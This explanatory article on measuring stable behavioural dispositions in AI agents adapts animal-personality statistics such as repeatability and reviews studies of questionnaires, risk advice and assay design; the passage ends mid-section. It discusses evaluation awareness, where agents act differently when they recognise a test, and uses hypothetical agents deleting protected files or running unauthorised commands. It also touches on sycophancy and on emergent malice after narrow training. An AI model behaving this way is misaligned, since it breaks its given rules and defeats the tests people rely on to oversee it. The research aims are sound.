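# Measuring whether AI agents show stable individual behavioural dispositions across runs

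## What counts as an individual and a stable disposition

A behavioural disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across occasions and distinguishes one individual from another. Biologists have worked for more than two decades on detecting such tendencies in animals, and researchers now look for them in AI agents, in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. Observing each agent once is not enough to identify a disposition. Suppose ten agents attempt the same task once each, and three break a rule, for example by deleting a file they were told to keep. Those three may always break the rule while the other seven never do, or all ten may be alike, each breaking it 30% of the time. No analysis of the ten results can distinguish these explanations, because both predict three breaches in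 ten runs.

Repeated runs can show whether a few agents always break a rule or all of them break it occasionally. Suppose each of ten agents attempts the task ten more times. If three agents always break the rule and the other seven never do, those three will produce thirty breaches and the others none. If all ten are alike, each with a 30% chance of breaking the rule on any run, each agent has a 96% chance of between one and six breaches and only about a 3% chance of none. Biologists call inferring individual differences from single measurements the "individual gambit". It is safe only for a behaviour that never varies within an individual. Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä, in *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, surveyed 430 researchers and found that 31% of those who had published on animal personality had at some point used single measurements.

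### What biologists look for

Research on animal personality studies behavioural differences between individuals of one species that last over time or hold across situations. Kaiser and Müller (2021), in *What is an animal personality?*, extract three criteria from the field's practice: individuals must differ, the differences must be stable for some period, and they must carry over across contexts. Many published definitions join the last two with "and/or", so either is enough. Kaiser and Müller also point out that nobody can assess an individual in isolation. A beetle is bold only by comparison with other beetles, and we can't tell whether an agent that breaks rules 30% of the time is unusual until we measure its peers.

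The field has three main tools. Repeatability is the share of all variation in a behaviour that comes from differences between individuals, from 0 to 1. A reaction norm is the line that describes how one individual's behaviour changes as a condition changes. *Behavioural reaction norms* (Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues) proposed using it to study average behaviour and responsiveness together. A behavioural syndrome, as *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) uses the term, is a set of behaviours that correlate across situations, as when the more aggressive animals are also the more active ones.

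Animal behaviour is less consistent than the word "personality" suggests. Laskowski, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, cite a mean repeatability of 0.37, meaning that consistent differences between individuals account for 37% of the variation in behaviour. The rest comes from circumstances, measurement error and anything else that changes between occasions. Repeatability also depends heavily on the behaviour. Wuerz and Krüger (2015), in *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, put the same birds through five tests in six rounds, from about eight weeks of age to just over a year. Fearlessness, measured by the birds' tendency to freeze, had a repeatability of 0.52 across all six rounds. Willingness to approach an unfamiliar object had a repeatability of only 0.03, possibly because the experimenters changed the object between rounds. Activity,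 aggression and shyness were correlated in young adults but no longer correlated by maturity.

### From weights to agent

It is obvious what counts as an individual among the finches, but not among AI agents, and understanding why requires knowing roughly how an agent is made. A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The numbers inside the function that determine these probabilities are called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next token well. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using example answers and rewards for good outputs, so that the model behaves like a helpful assistant. A checkpoint is the set of weights that developers save at one point in this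 process. Both phases involve random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the training seed fixes these choices.

Chance also enters when the trained model generates text. Software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The sampling temperature, *T*, controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. If the model gives a token the score *z*, the probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). When two tokens' scores differ by 1, the odds favour the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and by 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, the software nearly always draws the top-scoring token. At ordinary temperatures, two runs from an identical prompt can diverge at a single token and end in different actions.

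A model becomes an agent through its harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) examines OpenClaw, a system in which each agent has a folder with separate text files for its character, operating rules and memories. A session persists between the times when a scheduler wakes the agent.

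### A ladder of candidate individuals

"The same agent" could therefore mean several things. The candidates form a nested ladder, in which each step down holds more in common.

| Individuals under comparison | What they share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | The general method of building language models | Developer, architecture, data, recipe and everything below |
| Models of one family with different data or recipes | Developer and much of the design | Size, choice of texts, training methods |
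| Pretraining runs of one recipe | Architecture, data and procedure | Starting weights and order of the data |
| Post-training runs from one pretrained model | Pretrained weights and post-training recipe | Random choices during post-training |
| Checkpoints of one training run | Recipe, seed and history up to the earlier checkpoint | Amount of training |
| Instances of one checkpoint | All weights | Context and sampling draws |
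| Instances with lasting memory or a persona | All weights | Stored notes, character description and accumulated history |

Evidence about individuals at one level, such as models, does not transfer to another, such as copies of one model. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from a large and varied set of real agent runs, that models have stable traits across tasks and harnesses. This result does not show whether two copies of one model differ in any lasting way, or why models differ from each other. A released model is normally the product of one pretraining run and one post-training seed, so a difference that seems to come from the training recipe may instead come from the random seed.

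*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares methods for teaching a low-cost robot arm from human demonstrations. With one method, SmolVLA, and 50 demonstrations, four training seeds produced models that succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. The models differed mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. With another method, ACT, the four seeds differed no more than would be expected by chance. Scores also varied when the same checkpoint was retested, so only repeated tests of each checkpoint could show whether the seeds mattered.

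Copies of a model share everything in its weights. Copies without memory also start every run from the same point, which makes them interchangeable for most purposes. Kaiser and Müller cite studies that found repeatable differences among genetically identical animals in identical conditions, which gives some reason not to rule out individuality among copies by definition. But those animals have bodies and histories that persist between tests. The nearest equivalent in AI is an instance that keeps notes or a persona between runs.

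Whether a persona makes a new individual is partly a matter of convention. *MTI* (2026), which presents a system for profiling AI agents by their behaviour, divides an agent into a fixed Core (architecture and weights) and a changeable Shell, which includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). It treats an agent with a new system prompt as a different agent. A biologist could equally treat the prompt as part of the environment and the change in behaviour as one individual's plasticity. The two conventions would give quite different repeatabilities from the same data, because the first counts the change as variation between individuals and the second counts it as variation within one.

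How much difference a persona makes is a separate, empirical question. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that run on the same build and differ only in their persona description. Given two prompts, a sceptical character added precautions that the other left out, such as documenting a coworker's conduct before going to a manager, but the core of their advice was the same. Two prompts are thin evidence, but they give some reason not to judge agents by tone, since agents that seem distinct in conversation may recommend much the same thing.

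### The weights, the running instance or the persona

Philosophers have debated the related question of what a language model's beliefs and desires belong to, if it has anything like them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates, including the model's weights. David Chalmers objects that a model in this sense is an abstract function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves very differently from one context to another. The hardware is a weaker candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the virtual instance, Beckmann and Butlin's term for the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever machines.

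Beckmann and Butlin base their case for the instance on its internal processing. Jonathan Birch holds that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this connection is too weak for a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also uses stored intermediate results from every earlier token, and that these can include something like a plan. For example, when researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the wording towards "rabbit".

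The rival argument starts from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Pushing the activity along one of them changes behaviour on almost any topic. Persona vectors help explain why training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The training shifts the model towards a character it could already play. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin discuss, had three open models play 275 roles and found that between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small test on a conversation that had drawn the model Qwen 3 32B into claiming to be conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it answered "ghost in the machine" every time, but after they edited only the stored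 traces of the persona, it answered "language model" every time.

If machinery of this kind underlies characters, each stretch of conversation under one persona could count as an individual. More radically, a persona could count as a single individual wherever the model runs it, even across thousands of simultaneous conversations. This second view attributes dispositions to the persona, where they seem to recur, but it implies an individual whose parts share no memories and may believe contradictory things at the same moment. It also requires real boundaries between personas, and the evidence for those is still partial. Beckmann and Butlin leave open what should count as the individual.

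Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, take a more sceptical view and deny that language-model agents meet the ordinary conditions for being agents. They argue that an agent must be identifiable, continuous within a session, persistent across sessions and consistent. Language models keep no state between calls, sample their outputs at random, react strongly to small changes of wording and interact with the world only through text. On their view, adding a memory carries old text forward but does not remove the randomness or the sensitivity to wording.

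These are good reasons to doubt that a stable individual exists by default, but weaker reasons not to look for one. Animals also vary randomly from one occasion to the next, and repeatability compares the differences between individuals with that variation. Perrier and Bennett themselves call for measurement, and their *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes scores for it. Its persistence score compares an agent's accounts of its identity and goals across sessions. A disposition requires both consistency within an agent and differences between agents, and this score measures only the consistency. Ten agents that all gave the same account in every session would each score the maximum, even though nothing would distinguish one from another.

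A behavioural study needs a rule for deciding which runs belong to the same individual, even if it doesn't settle what has a mind. Each position in the debate supplies such a rule. If the individual is the set of weights, the experimenter restarts the model and pools the runs. If it is the instance, the repeated measurements must come from one continuing session or from sessions connected by a lasting memory. If it is the persona, runs belong together whenever the same character is active.

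### The word "personality"

Biologists also disagree about what to call the differences they find. Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, reserve "personality" for animals whose behaviour is rich enough to require explanation by emotion, cognition and other psychological processes. This excludes stable differences in running speed, tremors and, on present evidence, all sea anemone behaviour. Beekman and Jordan (2017), in *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights*, dismiss the whole field as a rebranding of more rigorous ones. Those who accept the word define it differently. In the survey by Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 47% took animal personality to mean differences in average behaviour, while 39% thought it also implied limited flexibility.

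*MTI* prefers the term "temperament" for AI because, it argues, a model's tendencies are in place once training ends and do not develop afterwards. That holds for fixed weights but is doubtful for an agent with lasting memory. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, for example, were barred from rewriting their own character files because an earlier case had shown personality drift.

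Roche, Careau and Binning (2016) give the most useful reply to this debate in *Demystifying animal 'personality' (or not)*. They observe that if a quarter of the variation in a behaviour lies between individuals, it is precise to say that its repeatability is 0.25, and debating whether 0.25 amounts to personality adds nothing. The calculation uses a record of which individual did what on which occasion. It works the same way for finches and for checkpoints, and it assumes no inner life in either. This approach is consistent with Adolphs and Xu's position, since they ask only for a different term where behaviour is all that needs explaining, and "disposition" is a suitable one.

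High repeatability for rule-breaking would not show that an agent has bad values, or any values. Laskowski and colleagues advise researchers to name a behaviour by what they measured, such as the time an animal takes to leave a refuge, and to keep words like "boldness" for the discussion. For the agents in the opening example, that means recording how often each one deleted the protected file and leaving open whether any of them is reckless.

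## Choosing what to record: questionnaires, games and agent logs

Researchers record the behaviour of AI models by administering questionnaires, staging games and other tasks, or reading the logs of agents at ordinary work. A standard situation for recording behaviour is called an assay, and evidence for a disposition can't be better than the assay that produced it. An assay should give similar scores when the same individual takes it again, measure the behaviour it is named after, and predict what the individual does elsewhere, especially in real use. Meeting the first requirement is no evidence of meeting the other two. For example, the number of letters in a model's name repeats perfectly and differs between models, but it doesn't measure risk-taking.

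### Do questionnaire scores repeat?

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, present PERSIST, a test of how steady models' questionnaire answers are. They collected over 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to more than 600 billion weights. One questionnaire covered the "Big Five" human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Another covered Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated how well each of 71 statements applied to them, from 1 to 5. The researchers put the statements in 250 different orders and paraphrased each one 100 times. They also varied the character the model was told to play, whether it could see its earlier answers, and whether it reasoned step by step before answering.

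Reordering alone changed the answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, the answers to a single question had a standard deviation, or typical distance from their average, of more than 0.3 points. Larger models were steadier, though they also gave more extreme answers, which leave less room to vary. Step-by-step reasoning generally made answers less steady, perhaps because a model writes a different justification each time and so reaches a different rating. Replacing human-centred statements, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before.

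Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but their results do not establish that. A trait score averages roughly nine questions, so if the answers varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question would shrink to about 0.1 for the trait. Whether 0.1 is large depends on how much trait scores differ between models. Outside the reasoning comparison, they also set the sampling temperature to zero, so most of the variation they measured came from changed conditions.

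In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave another Big Five questionnaire to four models and to two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, both of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Scores barely moved over five trials under neutral conditions. They then told the models to imagine being in one of six places, such as a bar, or having just been through one of six life events. After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on a scale with a maximum of 60. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places.

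The stable baselines are compatible with the instability in PERSIST because Yu and colleagues repeated the questionnaire in one setting and looked at whole trait scores, while Tosato and colleagues changed the setting and looked at single questions. Question order can affect answers because, in most of PERSIST, the model could see its earlier questions and answers, so a new order gave it a different text to continue. When each question starts a fresh conversation, the order has no effect. Anyone who claims that scores repeat therefore needs to specify what the experimenter held constant.

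Stable baselines are also weaker evidence of individuality than they seem. Neuroticism scores were repeatable, but they were low to moderate in every system Yu and colleagues tested, so they did little to distinguish the systems. Their further claim that models react to life events far more strongly than people do is questionable. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on three traits changed by more than 12 points after the imagined divorce, but the coefficient used to compare it with people is close to the human one.

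### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Twelve instruction-following models completed questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking task, each model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. Other tasks measured stereotyping, honesty about uncertainty, and sycophancy, the tendency to give up an answer when the user disagrees.

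Research on people predicts the direction of many links between traits and behaviour on tasks. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to play an agreeable character sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on its sycophancy.

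These results are weaker evidence about differences between models than they appear to be. Han and colleagues ran each model under nine combinations of system prompt and temperature, three times each, and fitted a separate regression for each model and task. Such a regression can show whether a model takes more risks in the runs where it describes itself as more extraverted, but not whether models that describe themselves as extraverted take more risks than other models. The comparison with human patterns is also stricter than prediction requires, because a reliable link in the opposite direction would still help predict behaviour.

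The wording of the questions matters too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 11 models, compared broad Big Five statements with statements about the task itself, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in this game. It measured how closely answers matched behaviour by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The Big Five statements barely predicted behaviour. The task-specific statements had an average correlation of 0.40 across the risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty tasks, provided that the model answered them in the same conversation as the task.

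Part of that success came from the model being able to see its questionnaire answers during the task. When the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, and the one for the card game was weak both times (0.22 and 0.12). Only two models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The settings in which a model was most sycophantic also differed between the two kinds of session, so no questionnaire could have predicted sycophancy in both.

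*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 models using a new questionnaire, which addressed the objection that human questionnaires don't suit language models. The 300 items were about things these models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The answers formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Scores were highly repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 across runs.

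To compare these scores with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 free responses to everyday prompts. Language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings were noisy, but they agreed moderately with the language models' ratings, at 0.51, so raters could see differences between models that the self-descriptions might have predicted. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that was not clearly different from zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

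The questionnaire's plain statements and short scenarios also produced unrelated rankings of the models for the same behaviours, with an average correlation of −0.07. At least one of these formats must therefore be measuring something other than the intended behaviour, even if its scores are repeatable.

Questionnaire answers are also an imperfect guide to how agents behave at work. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour, and their answers only partly matched what they did in logged tasks. One question was about what the assistant does when it can't satisfy every constraint, which is close to rule-following. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* reports a correlation of 0.07 between self-reported extraversion and energetic behaviour in agent logs.

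A weak link between questionnaire answers and behaviour is not unique to language models. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites work by Dang, King and Inzlicht, who found that self-reports and behavioural tests of the same human trait, including risk preference, correlate at only about 0 to 0.20.

### When a survey does predict behaviour

Many people consult chatbots about decisions, so the advice models give matters in its own right. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a considerable gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave when advising users. But *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) found that, for risk, a survey does predict advice.

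The study tested 54 models from six developers and analysed data from 547 people. In the main survey, DOSPERT, respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as taking a skydiving class or voicing an unpopular opinion. A second test offered choices between a gamble and a guaranteed payment. Both people and models took a version with a $10 prize, while only models took a version with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.

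The behaviour to be predicted was how people and models responded to real dilemmas. In one experiment, 254 people each described two risky decisions from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career, and then chose between a riskier reply from Grok 4.20 and a more cautious one from GPT-5.6 Terra. In another, 293 people each wrote advice on four of these dilemmas. The models chose replies and wrote advice for all 508 dilemmas, and another language model judged which of two pieces of advice was riskier. Fish and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 dilemmas from chatbot conversations.

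Before the analysis, they excluded models whose answers might be too confused or inconsistent to reveal a preference. To stay in, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- **Competence:** at least 95% correct on a set of questions about reasoning with risk.
- **Surveys:** an average standard deviation of no more than 0.12 across repeated answers, after rescaling each question to run from 0 to 1.
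- **Lotteries:** choices close to a single switch from the gamble to the guaranteed payment as that payment rose (a distance of at most 0.12), and closer still to a pattern in which a higher payment never made the gamble more popular (at most 0.04).
- **Dilemmas:** at least 40% of comparisons between a model's own replies to one dilemma judged equally risky.

Only 29 of the 54 models passed. The human samples also shrank, from 420 people per experiment to 254 and 293, mainly because Fish and colleagues removed people who failed attention or comprehension checks or seemed to have used AI to write their dilemmas.

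The survey predicted both the advice that models preferred and the advice they gave. Lottery choices predicted neither.

| Relationship tested | 29 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and preference for the riskier reply | 0.53 points per survey point; 28% of variation explained | 0.17 points per survey point; 1.7% explained |
| Small lotteries and preference for the riskier reply | Not significant; 4.7% explained | Not significant; 0.1% explained |
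| Survey and riskiness of written advice | Significant; about 16% explained | No relationship found |
| Lotteries and riskiness of written advice | Not significant | No relationship found |

Preference for the riskier reply ranges from −2 to 2. The 16% is the square of the correlation, about 0.40, calculated from the scores that Fish and colleagues list for the 29 models.

The practical effect on advice was modest. For each extra point on the survey, a model was 5.1 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option, with a standard error of 2.3. The 29 models' scores span only 1.28 points, so the estimated difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is about 6.5 percentage points. The attitude of the person asking had no clear effect (3.2 points, with a standard error of 2.4). This is some evidence that models were not simply telling people what they wanted to hear,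 though the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out.

Fish and colleagues describe the survey as more predictive for models than for people. Part of the difference in explained variation probably reflects the amount of data, since each person rated replies to two dilemmas and each model rated replies to 508. The steeper slope for models is better evidence of a real difference, because extra noise in people's ratings would not by itself make their slope shallower. Models from the same developer tended to score alike, so the 29 models provide less evidence than 29 unrelated ones would.

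The lotteries failed partly because models treated them as arithmetic problems. With a $10 prize, many chose whichever option had the higher expected value, so the lotteries could not distinguish models that behaved differently elsewhere. Larger prizes produced more varied choices but still didn't predict advice. Risk-taking may also differ by subject. Claude Opus 5 rated whitewater rafting 5 out of 7, yet it preferred a certain $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average.

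The main finding held under different wordings of the prompts, and five newer models roughly followed the same trend, although two others failed the consistency rules. More reasoning strengthened the link between models' survey answers and the advice they wrote, and at the lowest reasoning setting the link was no longer clear. In PERSIST, reasoning made one model's answers to a question more variable. The two results are compatible because averaging over repeated answers can still reveal differences between models.

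A weakness of the advice measure is that it relies on a language model as judge. The judge matched people's verdicts exactly 66% of the time, against 39% expected by chance. Contreras found that models' self-descriptions on one trait, responsiveness, correlated 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Agreement between a survey and an AI judge may therefore exaggerate how well the survey predicts what people would notice.

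The findings differ from those of Contreras partly because Fish and colleagues studied one specific tendency, used far more situations and kept only consistent models. Removing models whose answers vary a lot tends to raise repeatability among those that remain, so an estimate from the 29 models they kept would probably be too high for all 54. Both studies compare models, and neither tests whether two copies of one model differ.

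### From the laboratory to the field

Biologists have tested whether behaviour in captivity predicts behaviour in the wild. Fisher, James and colleagues (2015), in *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, filmed wild field crickets around their burrows in northwest Spain. During the same season they repeatedly caught the crickets, tested them indoors and released them.

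All three behaviours they studied were repeatable indoors, to a similar degree. Outdoors, only activity remained clearly repeatable.

| Behaviour | Repeatability indoors | Repeatability outdoors | Did the indoor test predict outdoor behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.32 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Exploration | 0.29 | 0.12 | Possibly; just short of significance |
| Shyness | 0.25 | 0.06 | No |

Of the three traits, shyness, which Fisher and colleagues define as aversion to risk, is the closest to risk-taking in AI agents. Indoors they timed how long a cricket took to leave a plastic tube, and outdoors how long it took to come back out of its burrow after a person walked by. These tests look alike, but their results were unrelated. The results of the two activity tests agreed, even though the tests look quite different, since one recorded movement around a box and the other counted departures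 from a burrow. How closely a test resembles the real situation is therefore a poor guide to whether it predicts behaviour there.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that the indoor test may have measured a reaction to stress, or that conditions outdoors shaped behaviour so strongly that individual differences disappeared. Similarly, an artificial test may provoke an unusual reaction in AI agents, and detailed instructions in a real job may leave them little room to differ.

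In 41% of indoor trials the cricket never left the tube, and Fisher and colleagues treated these trials as missing data. Recording the maximum time for these trials would have made some crickets look perfectly consistent, but leaving them out probably removed many of the shyest responses. Researchers face the same choice when a model refuses to take part or fails before it reaches the decision they want to record.

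### What a good assay needs

For risk-taking, cooperation and rule-following, it is best to start by recording what an agent does when its choice affects the outcome of a task. The test should include many versions of the situation, so that the score doesn't depend on one wording, and it should allow agents to behave differently from one another. Researchers should decide beforehand how to count refusals and failures. They should also compare the scores with a second test of the same behaviour and with logs of real use. If they include a questionnaire, they should give it in a separate conversation, because the answers can influence what the agent does next.

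A test of risk-taking needs a choice that arithmetic alone can't settle, such as one between a quick repair that could lose data and a slow one that couldn't. Researchers should check separately that the agent understands the odds, since a miscalculation can look like boldness. Varying the size and kind of possible loss would show whether a single score for risk-taking makes sense.

Cooperation is harder to isolate, because an agent in a repeated game may cooperate only to avoid retaliation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by examining the final round, when there are no later decisions to plan for. Even there, preferences elicited outside the game did not reliably predict the outcomes of models' choices. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff, while for the partner's payoff it depended on the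 game and the model. Incoherent stated preferences do not fully explain this, because in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each model and topic predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit it. A test of cooperation should therefore use several games, include rounds with no later decisions, and record both players' payoffs.

To test rule-following, the agent must have read the rule, be able to obey it and have some reason to break it. Without such a reason, every agent may score perfectly, and the test will then reveal no differences between them. In the earlier example of the protected file, the experimenter could make the task need more disk space, so that deleting the file would be a tempting shortcut. The log should show whether the agent read the instruction. A run that crashes before the agent needs the space should count as incomplete,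 because it provides no evidence of obedience.

An agent may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fish and colleagues compare this to the way people change their behaviour when observed, and add that standard questionnaires such as DOSPERT are almost certainly in the models' training data. Repeating a test won't reveal the problem, because an agent that always recognises the test and always behaves carefully in it will score consistently. New scenarios based on real tasks reduce the risk. Researchers can also run matched versions with and without signs of a test, such as obviously fictional names. If behaviour changes, the agent is probably responding to those signs. If it doesn't, the agent may still be recognising the test from something both versions share, so researchers still need to compare the results with behaviour in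 real use.

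## Repeatability: the share of variation that belongs to the individual

Once an assay has given several scores for each individual, researchers can calculate repeatability, R, from two variances:

R = V_among / (V_among + V_within)

V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. V_among is the variance of the individuals' underlying averages, and V_within is the variance of one individual's scores around its own average. R is 0 when all individuals have the same underlying average, and 1 when each individual always gets the same score but different individuals get different scores.

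Both variances come from the simplest mixed-effects model, which splits every score into three parts:

score = overall mean + individual effect + residual

The individual effect is the part of an individual's difference from the overall mean that is the same in every run. The residual is whatever remains in a particular run. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, with variances V_among and V_within. Two runs of one individual share only its individual effect, so R is also the expected correlation between them. Statisticians therefore call R an intraclass correlation (ICC), where the "class" is all the runs of one individual. *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, by Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, points out that for behaviour the residual contains real responses to unrecorded conditions as well as measurement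 error.

### A worked example

Suppose we train a model ten times with the same recipe and take one checkpoint from each run. Each checkpoint plays a game five times, and in each play it chooses how much of a budget to stake on a risky option. The score for each play is the share of the budget staked, from 0 to 1.

The variance among a checkpoint's five scores averages 0.01 across the ten checkpoints. This average is called the mean square within, and it estimates V_within directly. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, so a checkpoint that stakes 40% on average will usually stake between 30% and 50%.

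The ten checkpoints' averages have a variance of 0.022. This slightly overestimates V_among, because five-run averages would differ a little even if the checkpoints were identical. Chance contributes V_within / 5, or 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, which leaves 0.02 for V_among. Textbooks usually reach the same result by multiplying the variance of the averages by the number of runs to get the mean square among, here 0.11, and then computing (0.11 − 0.01) / 5 = 0.02. R is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01), or 0.67.

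The subtraction matters most when there are few runs. Without it, ten identical checkpoints with two runs each would appear to have a repeatability of about 0.33. The subtraction can push the estimate below zero when the checkpoints' averages happen to be very close, and mixed-model software usually reports such a result as zero. The software also handles unequal numbers of runs, which are common when some runs crash.

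### From one run to an average of several

The 0.67 describes how well a single run reflects a checkpoint's tendency. An average of several runs does better, because averaging *k* runs divides V_within by *k* and leaves V_among as it was. The reliability of the average is therefore V_among / (V_among + V_within / *k*). For five runs this is 0.02 / 0.022, or 0.91. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result from R alone:

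reliability of an average of *k* runs = *k*R / (1 + (*k* − 1)R)

With R at 0.67 and *k* at 5, this is 3.33 / 3.67, again 0.91. If the experimenter ran each checkpoint five more times, the new averages would correlate with the old ones at about 0.91. When R is 0.37, the same reliability requires 17 runs per checkpoint.

The formula assumes that the residuals of different runs are independent. If a faulty tool affects all five runs of a checkpoint in the same way, averaging won't remove the error. Researchers should also say whether they are reporting R (0.67) or the reliability of the five-run average (0.91), since both figures describe the same checkpoints. More runs raise the reliability of the average but leave R unchanged, although they make the estimate of R more precise.

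### Yes/no outcomes

Tests of rule-following often have a yes-or-no result, such as whether the agent deleted a protected file. If each agent has its own probability of deleting the file, V_among is the variance of those probabilities. The total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall deletion rate, so at a rate of 30% it is 0.21. In the earlier example of ten agents, R is 1 if three always delete the file and the rest never do, and 0 if all ten have the same 30% chance of deleting it.

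Suppose half the agents delete the file in 20% of runs and the other half in 40%. The variance of these probabilities is 0.01 and the total variance across runs is 0.21, so R is about 0.05, even though half the agents break the rule twice as often as the rest. R is low because a single yes or no provides little information about the agent. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging 50 runs per agent would raise the reliability to 0.71.

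That calculation uses the observed scale, the yes/no results themselves. Researchers can also calculate R on a latent scale, by assuming that each agent has a hidden propensity and breaks the rule when this propensity plus random noise crosses a threshold. In the most common version, the logistic model, the propensity is the agent's log odds of breaking the rule, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the noise has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. V_among is then the variance of the agents' log odds, which is 0.24 in the example, so R is 0.24 / (0.24 + 3.29), or 0.07.

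The two scales differ much more for rare behaviour. If half the agents break a rule in 1% of runs and the other half in 4%, R is about 0.01 on the observed scale and 0.13 on the latent scale. The observed figure measures how well one run predicts another, which here is very poorly. The latent figure compares the underlying propensities and depends less on how common the behaviour is. Nakagawa and colleagues say that researchers usually want the observed scale, though the latent one is easier to calculate. A repeatability figure for rule-breaking means little unless readers know which scale it uses.

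Counts, such as the number of unauthorised commands in a session, raise a similar problem. Chance has a larger relative effect on small counts, so longer sessions can give a higher R for the same agents.

### Removing known influences

Researchers can add a known source of variation to the statistical model as a separate term. Suppose two language models judge how risky the agents' actions were, one more harshly than the other, and each scores half of every checkpoint's runs. The variance is 0.02 among checkpoints, 0.02 between judges and 0.01 residual. Unadjusted repeatability divides the variance among checkpoints by the sum of all three, which gives 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.40. Adjusted repeatability leaves the variance between judges out of the denominator, which gives 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67.

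Adjusting for the judges makes sense because they are part of the measurement, not of the agents' behaviour. Adjustment is harder to justify for something agents would also face in use, such as how tempting a shortcut is. The adjusted R would apply to agents at a fixed level of temptation, so it would overstate how well one run predicts another when temptation varies.

Researchers can also adjust too much by accident. Nakagawa and colleagues note that standard software leaves out the variance explained by fixed effects, which are influences whose average effect the statistical model estimates, such as a treatment or temperature. Many published repeatabilities are therefore adjusted unintentionally. Another error is to adjust for a characteristic of the individuals themselves. For example, a study that compares AI models and adjusts for their size removes any difference in risk-taking associated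 with size. Nakagawa and colleagues advise researchers to report every variance component so that readers can calculate whichever version of repeatability they need. The next section explains the further terms needed when every AI model attempts the same tasks in several harnesses.

### Telling individuality from noise

Identical individuals can produce a high R by chance. If ten identical checkpoints are each run twice and their scores follow a normal distribution, one experiment in twenty will give an R of 0.50 or more. With five runs each, that threshold falls to 0.18.

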